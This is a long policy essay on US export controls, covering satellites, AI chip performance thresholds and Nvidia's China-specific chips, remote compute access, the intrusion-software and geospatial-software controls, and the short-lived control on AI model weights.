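Suppose a communications satellite carries a camera that exceeds the Munitions List threshold. If engineers designed the camera from the outset as part of the satellite's mission, the whole satellite becomes a defense article. If the camera is a "hosted payload", which uses spare space and power for a separate mission and does not control the satellite, the satellite stays on the Commerce list. The camera could take the same pictures in both cases, so the distinction is hard to reconcile with the State Department's preference for controlling satellites by what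 they can do. However, it prevents one hosted payload from subjecting the owner of a large commercial satellite to stricter controls.

A part can also take the class of the whole. If an American company builds a 30-meter antenna, which is on the Munitions List, into a Commerce-listed satellite before exporting the satellite, the Commerce rules cover the antenna too. The company needs a State Department licence to ship the same antenna separately to a French factory.

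A product could be classified the same way as one of its parts because it contains the part at all, because the part makes up enough of the product's value, or because the part gives the product a controlled function. Officials would face the same choice with an agent product that contains a controlled model. The value test would be especially hard to apply to a part that has no separate price, and the function test requires officials to decide what the finished product is for.

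## Computer chips and performance thresholds

Computer chips look easier to classify than satellite parts because manufacturers publish each chip's speed. US officials have therefore relied mainly on numerical performance thresholds to control powerful computing, first for supercomputers and, since 2022, for the chips that train and run AI models.

In the 1990s US export officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1996 an American company could sell a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in China or Russia without an individual licence, but only up to 2,000 MTOPS to a military one. Ordinary computers soon reached these limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer because it was fast enough to come under the export rules. The government kept raising the limit, which reached 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, about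 27 times the civilian figure of 1996. Buyers could also wire many cheap computers together, so limiting the speed of a single machine became less effective each year. Officials adopted a new unit in 2006 but had to keep raising the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* includes one of these later increases.

### The 2022 limits and the chips built to fit them

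In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent an "is informed" letter to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, requiring a licence to sell its A100 and H100 to China. That October, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) turned the restriction into a public rule. The new entry, ECCN 3A090, covered only chips that met both of two thresholds. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

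The rule limited interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, because developers train a large model on hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. The A100 ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia quickly offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, also at 400, compared with 900 for the H100. Both chips fell below the interconnect limit, so 3A090 did not cover them.

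The slower connection was a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers arranged the work so that the chips spent little time waiting for data. BIS had concluded in 2023 that some chips the rule did not cover "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did.

### TPP and performance density

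In October 2023 BIS rewrote the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a second rule with the same title, dropped the interconnect limit. Companies had complained that there were several ways to count operations, so BIS also defined the measure of processing power more strictly and named it total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak operations per second (trillions)} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

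A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on most data sheets. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its highest score at any bit length. The exporter must ignore the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, although many advertised figures are doubled to include it. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. An H100 performs 989 trillion, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

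BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters (counting only parts made with advanced transistors). Without it, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the limit of 4,800, but its performance density would be 19.4, the same as the H100's.

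The strictest paragraph, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. All four small chips would therefore need licences. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could send lower-tier chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, unless officials objected.

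| Chip | TPP | Density | Position under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 and H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,290 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, but a gaming chip, so notification could suffice |
| RTX 4090D | about 4,700 | 7.7 | Outside 3A090 as a gaming chip |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside 3A090 |

Chips are usually exported inside other products. A server with an AI chip, for example, may also have encryption that puts it under 5A002. The 2022 rule covered such products with a catch-all for anything elsewhere on the list that performed as well as a 3A090 chip, but exporters objected that they could not tell what it included. In 2023 BIS instead added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine existing ECCNs. The server is now classified under 5A002.z, which keeps it with other encryption products and applies the chip restrictions to it,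 so no one has to decide whether it is essentially an encryption device or an AI computer.

### Gaming cards and data centres

The 2023 limits would have covered many chips for video games, so BIS excluded any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". BIS wanted to avoid controlling more and more consumer products as they improved.

The RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card, was too fast for the exclusion. In December 2023 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D for China, with about 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Its density of 7.7 would put it in the strictest tier if Nvidia sold it for data centres. The next-generation RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, and Nvidia made a 5090D for China with a TPP of about 4,750.

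The exclusion combines a numerical threshold with a test of the maker's purpose, much like the tariff heading for vehicles "principally designed" to carry people. It doesn't depend on what buyers do with the chips. In late 2023, press reports described workshops in China stripping RTX 4090 cards and rebuilding them with coolers suited to racks of AI servers.

A foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, may know even less about their purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) therefore added a note to 3A090.a that requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centres, unless it can show otherwise. One way is to have a trusted packaging company confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an account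 of the November 2026 rule, explains that BIS has since narrowed these options for designers from certain countries.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It is an H100-sized chip with most of its processing power disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and the extra silicon area lowers its density to 2.9, under the limit of 3.2.

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, which makes it much worse for training. But it reads its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350 for the H100, and neither TPP nor density measures this speed. A chip has to read all of a typical model's weights to produce each word or word fragment for a single user. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, so the H20 can produce at most about 57 fragments a second and the H100 about 48.

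In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or interconnect speed, to China. The published limits did not change. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the company said that officials had promised to grant licences for the H20, whose specifications had not changed, and in August President Trump confirmed an arrangement under which the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue.

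In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The H200 stays in 3A090.a and still needs a licence, but officials now decide applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, though its TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit.

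The conditions discourage companies from designing another chip for China alone. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers, so a China-only chip would have a quota of zero. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment, so officials do not have to rely on the manufacturer's data sheet.

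Since the testing takes place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan must pass through American customs on the way to China. The day before the rule took effect, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips that included the H200. The proclamation identified them by ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, which shows that a tariff can be based on a metric used in export controls. It also exempted chips for American data centres, so the duty depends partly on how a chip will be used.

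### Is redesign compliance or evasion?

Nvidia said in 2022 that the A800 met the government's clear test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. On this view, a company complies with a threshold by designing its product to stay within it. The Supreme Court took much the same view of importers in the dispute over dark sugar.

Chipmakers also argue that lost sales weaken the industry the controls are supposed to protect. Companies commenting on the 2022 rule warned that foreign manufacturers would stop using American parts and that Chinese products would replace them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) states that American leadership in chips strengthens national security as well as the economy.

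Officials answer that the number is only a proxy for the capability they want to keep from China's military. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the threshold and China could still use it for AI, she would control that chip the next day. BIS described its density limit as a way to prevent "technical workarounds".

The chipmakers have the better legal argument, since nobody disputes that the A800 was outside the 2022 limits. But the A800 had only its interconnect speed cut, by a third, and kept all of its processing power, so the rule achieved little. That is a fair reason to change a rule. The H20 had 85 percent less processing power, which was what the 2023 limits measured, and officials then objected to its memory. This was harder on the company, which had spent heavily on a chip that met the published limits and really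 was worse for training.

BIS can also change its limits far more easily than customs officers can change a tariff, because it can publish a new chip rule without advance notice or send a letter to one firm. This helps officials respond to redesigned chips but makes the thresholds less useful for planning a product that takes years to develop.

### How numerical limits age

With a well-defined numerical threshold, two exporters will classify the same chip the same way, and a laboratory can check the result without reviewing anyone's correspondence. The TPP formula has also accommodated an important technical change, AI developers' move from 16-bit to 8-bit and 4-bit operations. Chips perform these shorter operations faster, but the formula multiplies speed by bit length, which prevents the change from inflating the score.

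The limit of 4,800 has not kept pace with improvements in chips. It is just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, while the company's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Whether officials should raise the limit depends on their goal. If they want to keep China a certain distance behind the United States, the limit should rise as American chips improve. If they want to deny China a particular military capability, it should stay where it is, or even fall as programmers learn to do more with the same chips. Officials raised the supercomputer limits because they could not sensibly restrict machines that were becoming common everywhere. That reason applies less to AI chips above 4,800, which few companies make.

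BIS included scheduled increases in the foundry note. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit of 30 billion transistors rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Officials don't have to write a new rule for each increase, but they have to guess the pace of progress in advance.

Limits on whole systems are harder to apply because owners can enlarge a system after buying it. Since 2022, BIS has restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, which it defines as machines capable of 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a 65-by-64-foot room with a 10-foot ceiling. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a computer below the limit and quietly upgrade it with parts from another supplier. BIS replied that exporters should evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business. It also said that computers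 connected over the internet across long distances do not form a supercomputer.

### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. A 2009 BIS opinion held that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use chips in Malaysia that suppliers would need a licence to ship to them.

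The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted remote access to advanced chips from 19 November 2026. The rule controls the chips and leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place. It also removed the ECCN for AI model weights. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials argued that customers should not be able to use remote computing to get around existing restrictions on shipping the technology.

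Computing power counts as significant above 12 million aggregate TPP. Under BIS's licence application instructions, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, aggregate TPP is the sum of each chip's TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. For comparison, the abandoned 2025 framework would have allowed many countries 790 million TPP each, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts at roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

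Suppose a Malaysian company has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese laboratory. The rented chips total 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the company rents out 800, the total is 12.7 million and it needs a licence. It cannot avoid this by putting 400 chips in each of two linked data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. BIS does not combine distant computers in this way when it defines a supercomputer.

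The licence requirement also applies if the data centre takes on the Chinese customer after the chips arrive, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country even if the chips do not move. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply, so the chips remain controlled inside a foreign-made server, much as ITAR parts do inside a foreign satellite.

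The limit would be more likely to slow a determined laboratory than to stop it. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which is 57 days of continuous work on its 2,048 H800s. With 758 chips of the same speed, just below the limit, the same training would take about five months. A laboratory might also rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected operators, since the limit appears to apply to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer.

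BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considered them not to pose the same threat. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the exemption as covering online shops and social media companies. The exemption makes commercial sense because these companies use enormous amounts of computing power for work with no obvious military value.

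But under the exemption, whether an operator needs a licence depends on what program its chips are running. If a Chinese retailer rented 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to recommend products to shoppers, the operator would need no licence under this provision. It would need one if the retailer used the same chips at night to train a language model. An inspector could not distinguish the two cases from the chips' TPP and would have to examine the customer's work. Even that might not be enough, because engineers now build some recommenders from the same kind of neural network as chatbots.

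## Software controlled by its function

The exemption for recommender systems depends on what a program does. Export officials had already written two sets of list entries that define software by its function. In 2013 governments agreed to control tools for breaking into computers, but the wording turned out to cover much of the work of people who protect computers. In 2020 the United States controlled a type of software for training neural networks on satellite images. That entry was so specific that a programmer could avoid it with small changes.

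### What "intrusion software" means

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries to their shared dual-use list based on a new term, "intrusion software". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) gives the definition. A developer must have specially designed or modified the software to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that confines a program to a sealed-off part of the computer. The software must also do at least one of two things:

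- extract data from a computer or other network-capable device, or change data on it;
- alter the normal path of a program so that it will run instructions from outside.

Notes to the definition exclude debuggers, software that protects copyrighted files, and programs that owners install to track or recover a device.

The governments listed systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. They also listed the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. For example, when a company sells spyware to a police force, the list covers the console that officers use to prepare an infected file, send it to a suspect's phone and view what comes back, but not the program running on the phone.

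Governments had a good practical reason not to list intrusion software. It ends up on victims' devices, so if they had listed it, a traveler with an infected phone would have been carrying a controlled item across the border. Antivirus companies might also have needed licences to send samples to their own laboratories abroad.

The entry for technology caused more trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw, to prove the flaw is real. If the exploit escapes the browser's sandbox and runs the researcher's instructions, it meets the definition of intrusion software. The exploit itself is not on the list, but the researcher's notes on how to build it could fall under the entry as technology for developing intrusion software.

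### The 2015 proposal and its withdrawal

In May 2015 BIS proposed to require a licence for these items to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS said the controlled tools included penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses. The controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Applicants might have to give BIS the relevant source code.

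BIS also planned to deny export licenses by default for any item with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Singling out zero-day exploits was awkward because almost every flaw a researcher discovers is unknown to the maker until the researcher reports it.

BIS received almost 300 comments on the proposed controls. Google's employees wrote that the company would have to request thousands of licences, "maybe even tens of thousands", according to TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls*. They thought the rules could cover emails, instant messages and entries in bug-tracking systems. Under the deemed export rule, an engineer could also need a licence to explain an exploit to a foreign colleague in the same office. Bratus (2015),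 a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the language was too broad and vague, and that the agency's published answers to common questions fixed neither problem.

The exclusion for published material made the proposal look even stranger. A researcher could post the details of a flaw on a public website without a licence but might need one to send them privately to the foreign company that could fix it. Researchers usually prefer to tell the company first, so that attackers do not learn of the flaw before it is fixed.

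Critics disagreed about the source of the problem. The digital rights group EFF (2015) blamed BIS, noting that the British version of the controls did not try to cover exploits or interfere with vulnerability reporting. Google (2015) argued that only the Wassenaar members could fix the scope, at their annual meeting. Google's argument held up better, because the control on technology was part of the text that the governments had agreed to, and the United States renegotiated that text in 2016 and 2017 instead of amending its own proposal.

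Some opponents of surveillance had wanted the controls. Privacy International writes in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that it had cautiously welcomed them. It also concedes that a list entry needs a clear and objective specification, which is harder to write when surveillance equipment uses much the same techniques as legitimate products.

### The 2017 amendments and the 2021 rule

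The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three main changes that the Wassenaar members published in December 2017. The members replaced "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it with "command and control", which is narrower and better fits the spyware console. They excluded products that only deliver ordinary software updates, since an updater also puts new code on someone else's machine. They also excluded technology that people share for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

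The last change exempted the researcher's notes when they are shared for vulnerability disclosure, which means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. The researcher can therefore send the notes to the browser's maker free of the control, but selling the same notes to a spyware company can still be subject to it.

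BIS issued its new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule put hardware under ECCN 4A005, software under 4D004 and the technology for developing intrusion software under 4E001.c. It also created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which requires no application.

Under License Exception ACE, a Texas company could sell a penetration testing tool that falls under 4D004 to a German retailer without an individual licence. It could also sell the tool to a private hospital in China, because hospitals, banks, insurers and subsidiaries of US companies receive favorable treatment there. The exception would generally cover a sale to a Chinese software company only if the tool was for responding to an incident or disclosing a flaw. Otherwise the exporter would have to apply for a licence. The exception does not cover the Chinese government or any customer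 in Iran. It would not cover the German sale either if the Texas company had reason to know that the retailer would use the tool on a network without its owner's permission.

The tool is the same in every case and is listed because of its function, but whether it needs a licence depends largely on who buys it and for what purpose.

This version received only 12 comments. Some commenters still found it complicated, and one objected that companies would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before discussing a flaw. BIS agreed that companies would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement.

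BIS also closed a loophole in the final version, published in the Federal Register (2022). A hacking tool with certain encryption functions is classified under the encryption entries, which have their own licence exception. An exporter could have added encryption to a tool to escape the ban on unauthorized use, much as an importer adds a feature to a product to get a lower tariff. BIS wrote the same ban into the encryption exception for penetration testing and similar tools.

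BIS estimated that the rule would produce 170 extra licence applications a year. At 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour, that came to $2,520 for the entire country. A commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, and BIS replied that nobody had supplied a better one. The estimate covers the time to fill in applications but not the time to decide whether a product or customer requires a licence, which is probably the larger cost.

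### Software for reading satellite images

The second attempt was much narrower. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created ECCN 0D521. The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of network that scans an image with small filters, to analyze geospatial images and point clouds. (A point cloud is a set of measured positions that together map a surface.) The software also had to meet all four of these criteria:

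1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples of the thing they want to find.
2. It makes the positive examples more alike by standardizing their scale, color and rotation.
3. It trains the network to detect the object from the positive and negative examples.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in new images, by matching its rotational pattern with that of the examples.

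For example, a Virginia company might design a program to find military trucks in satellite photographs. An analyst clicks on 500 trucks and 500 things that are not trucks. The program rotates the images of the trucks so that they all face the same way, resizes them and evens out their color. It then trains a convolutional network on the examples and searches new photographs by comparing the rotational pattern of each object with that of the trucks. This program meets the opening description and all four criteria, so the company would have needed a licence to send it anywhere except Canada.

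A competitor's program might have the same interface and purpose but not standardize rotation. Instead, it might train its network on copies of each truck image rotated to many angles, so that the network learns to recognize a truck facing any direction. This common technique may work just as well. The program would fail the second criterion and so fall outside 0D521, although a foreign army could use it for the same job.

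Lawyers read the entry in much the same way. The law firm WSGR advised that software missing one criterion was likely outside the entry, but that separate programs that together met all the criteria were likely inside it. So an exporter could not avoid the control just by selling the labeling tool and the training tool separately. Paul Hastings, another firm, noted that "specially designed" might exclude software that could do the job but was not designed for it. One example would be a general tool for training image networks that suits X-rays and satellite photographs equally well. The entry's reach was still not perfectly clear. Braverman and Wong (2020) warned in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* that it included some software for autonomous vehicles.

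The entry, 0D521, also seems not to have covered a file containing only the trained network's weights, since such a file has no graphical interface and trains nothing. The matching entry for technology, 0E521, was empty. The Virginia company would have needed a licence to sell its training program to a foreign customer, but 0D521 would not have stopped it from training a truck detector in the United States and sending the customer the weights.

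The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put the software in a temporary series for items it wanted to control before finding them a permanent place on the list. A listing lasts one year, and BIS can extend it twice if the United States has proposed the control to other governments. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the United States made its proposal to the Wassenaar members within the first year. Because of the pandemic, the members did not formally meet in 2020 and did not discuss the proposal sufficiently in 2021. BIS used its second extension in January 2022. Any further extension would have required a published decision by the under secretary who heads the agency.

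No such decision appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of these temporary listings. As of June 2026, it still contained the full text of 0D521, with 6 January 2023 as the date on which the software would become EAR99 unless BIS renewed or moved the listing. The control therefore appears to have lapsed on that date. An exporter could easily miss this because the table keeps expired listings, including an epoxy whose date passed in 2016.

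### Broad and narrow definitions

The 2013 definition was too broad because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. A test of primary function, like the one that excludes a piano-tuning app from the encryption controls, would not have separated their tools, since a penetration testing tool's primary function is also to break into computers. Governments made the control workable by adding exclusions for certain purposes and, in the United States, conditions about customers, so an official can no longer apply it by examining the software alone.

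With 0D521, an official could check nearly everything by running the program and reading its code. Law firms welcomed the control's narrow scope. Export Compliance Daily's *Recently Released Export Control Signals BIS Intent to Narrowly Control Emerging Tech* (2020) reported Paul Hastings's view that BIS meant to capture only small slivers of technology. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any future ones should be narrow.

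A narrow entry spares most companies the cost of compliance, but it is only worth having if it blocks something useful. The four criteria in 0D521 described only one way to build a truck detector. They also required a convolutional network. In October 2020, nine months after BIS published the entry, Google researchers showed that a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, could classify images without convolutions. Software for training a transformer to find trucks would not have fit the entry, even if the transformer found them reliably.

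A cumulative list can be less fragile than the one in 0D521. The 2013 Wassenaar agreement also added an entry for equipment that monitors internet traffic on a network, which covered only products that performed every listed function. That entry received far fewer complaints in 2015 than the entries on intrusion software. This may be because its criteria described what the buyer gets from the system, while two of the four criteria in 0D521 described engineering methods the buyer might never notice. Exporters still found the monitoring entry complex because they had to examine many components of each system.

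### Whether spyware is a model for AI controls

In July 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* argued that governments should learn from spyware when they restrict frontier AI models. It is more about who gets access than how to define the software. Some countries never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement and others enforced its controls loosely, so spyware companies set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were easier. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it.

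The think tank sees the same pattern in AI. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's military, but the list does not prevent such sales. The article recommends that AI companies and resellers find out who ultimately owns their customers, that officials track individuals as well as firms, that the US Treasury screen investment abroad in offensive AI, and that allies act together.

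The comparison with spyware fits buyers better than sellers. In the spyware cases, the seller moved to escape its government, which is fairly easy for a company that consists mainly of a small staff and some code. A frontier developer also needs enormous data centers, and the United States controls the chips inside them, so moving would be harder for it. In the Singapore cases, the sellers did not move and the customers used subsidiaries. Ownership checks would help with that, but they would do less about distillation, the other problem the article raises, because a false name on an account also conceals the owner. Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling its Claude model through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

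The analogy is harder to apply to general-purpose agents because, unlike spyware, they have no recognizable function. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to check its billing system. The agent reads the code, finds a flaw that exposes patient records, writes an exploit to confirm it and drafts a repair. In writing the exploit, the agent may well have generated intrusion software. A criminal could ask the same agent to do the same work on the same system, without the repair.

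Whether ECCN 4D004 covers the agent depends on whether its developer "specially designed" or modified it to generate intrusion software. The developer could argue that the agent's skill at exploiting flaws comes from the same training as its skill at fixing them, and that none of it was peculiarly responsible for the exploits. If officials accept that argument, the control misses the most capable tools on the market. If they reject it, the entry could cover almost every strong coding model, along with the ordinary programming that most customers use it for. A version fine-tuned on exploits would be easier to classify as modified for the purpose, but controlling it would achieve little if the original could already produce them.

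Hosted access makes the 2013 distinction between the tool and its output less useful. A foreign customer who pays to use the agent over a network receives the exploit, which governments deliberately left off the control list, while the tool that generated it stays on the provider's servers. If the agent also explains how the exploit works, the explanation could be controlled technology, unless it is part of an effort to fix the flaw.

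A more promising test, used in License Exception ACE, is whether the owner of the target system has given permission. This separates the hospital from the criminal without anyone having to decide what the agent is for. A provider could ask for proof that a customer controls a system before letting the agent attack it, and could watch for signs of misuse. Checking permission would be difficult when the customer uploads a copy of widely used software, because a flaw in the copy also exists on every other machine that runs the software. The developer of an open-weight model cannot ask for proof at all, because users run the model on their own computers.

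## The US control on AI model weights, 2025 to 2026

Whether the hacking-tool entry covers an agent depends on what its developer designed it to do. In January 2025 BIS wrote an entry, ECCN 4E091, that covered the weights of closed models trained with a very large amount of computation, regardless of what the models were designed or used for. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. Its definitions are still worth reading because they deal with fine-tuned, compressed and distilled models, as any later entry for weights would have to.

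### How to count training

The entry's one-line heading covers the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> (100 trillion trillion) or more "operations". Parameters are any values a model learns in training, such as its weights. Operations include the mathematical operations in the initial training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those in collecting and curating the data.

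BIS illustrated the count with one layer of a network in which every input connects to every output. If the layer has $N$ weights, passing one piece of data through it takes $N$ multiplications and $N$ additions, or $2N$ operations. Working backward to find out how each weight should change takes another $4N$. Training on $D$ pieces of data therefore takes

$$C = 6ND$$

For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model with 500 billion weights and 33 trillion training tokens comes to

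$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{13}) = 9.9 \times 10^{25}$$

That is one percent below the threshold, and another 400 billion tokens would take the model over it. Training of this size would take 30,000 H100 chips a little over three months at 40 percent of their peak speed.

The formula is harder to apply to a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. Counting only the weights in use gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The entry refers to the operations that training requires, which favors the lower figure.

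An official could not check the total by examining the file, which shows how many weights a model has but not how much data the developer used to train it. BIS would have had to rely on the developer's records, whereas a laboratory can test a chip's speed directly.

### Why BIS chose computation

BIS called computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Researchers disagreed about whether to use it for more weights or more data, but BIS found a general consensus that more computation improves a model if its architecture stays the same. Developers also decide how much computation to use before they start training, so they could predict at that point how BIS would classify the model.

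BIS set the threshold just above the models of the time. Controlling smaller models would have been ineffective because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Officials expected the next generation of models to make it significantly easier to threaten national security, for example by helping people without expertise to build chemical or biological weapons. They focused on weights because someone who steals them can remove a model's safeguards more easily and keep using the model indefinitely.

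The consensus about computation holds only for a fixed architecture, and developers keep changing theirs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that they also improve models through more efficient algorithms and better design. If new methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and fall outside the entry. BIS could lower the threshold, but that might also cover older, weaker models that were trained less efficiently.

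Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better with more time. The entry counted the training that teaches a model to reason this way but not the computation it uses for each answer. BIS could reply that it was controlling a file, and that anyone who obtained the file would still need chips, which other entries controlled, to run it. That is a fair defence of the entry's scope, but the training total is still a weaker measure of what a model can do than it was when models answered immediately.

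BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available. Developers could calculate computation in advance, so it was a reasonable way to decide which of them should have to deal with BIS, though a weaker way to identify dangerous models.

### The exclusion for published weights

The entry did not control published weights. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". The beneficiaries it cited included small groups researching AI safety and small companies building translation tools.

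BIS also wanted to exempt closed models that were no better than the best open model, since nobody would have reason to steal them. To do this, officials had to estimate $B$, the amount of computation that the most efficient published methods would need to train a model that matched the best open model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. The entry did not cover closed models trained with less computation than $B$. $B$ was not supposed to fall when methods improved, so that exporters would have certainty.

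BIS explained this exclusion as covering closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open model, but the entry compared training computation, not power. If $B$ is 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be excluded even if secret training methods made it more powerful than every open model. BIS knew that such methods existed, because it cited them as one reason why closed models were ahead.

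The exclusion also made the reach of the American control depend on which models other developers published. If a Chinese company published a model that raised $B$ to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the entry would no longer cover any American closed model trained with less compute. As open models approached the frontier, the control would have come to cover only a few of the largest closed models.

#### An incentive to publish

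Critics said the exclusion created a perverse incentive, because a company might need a licence to send its weights to one customer in India but could post them publicly online without one. The 2015 proposal on hacking tools would have had a similar effect on researchers, who might have needed a licence to report a flaw privately but not to publish it.

The incentive was probably weak for the leading American developers. They earn money by selling access to models that nobody else has, and the rule placed no new restriction on hosted access. The incentive would have been stronger for a developer that sold copies of its weights, or one that valued a large foreign following over revenue from the model itself. In response, BIS planned to keep monitoring open models and act if the risks grew.

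#### Closed models built on open ones

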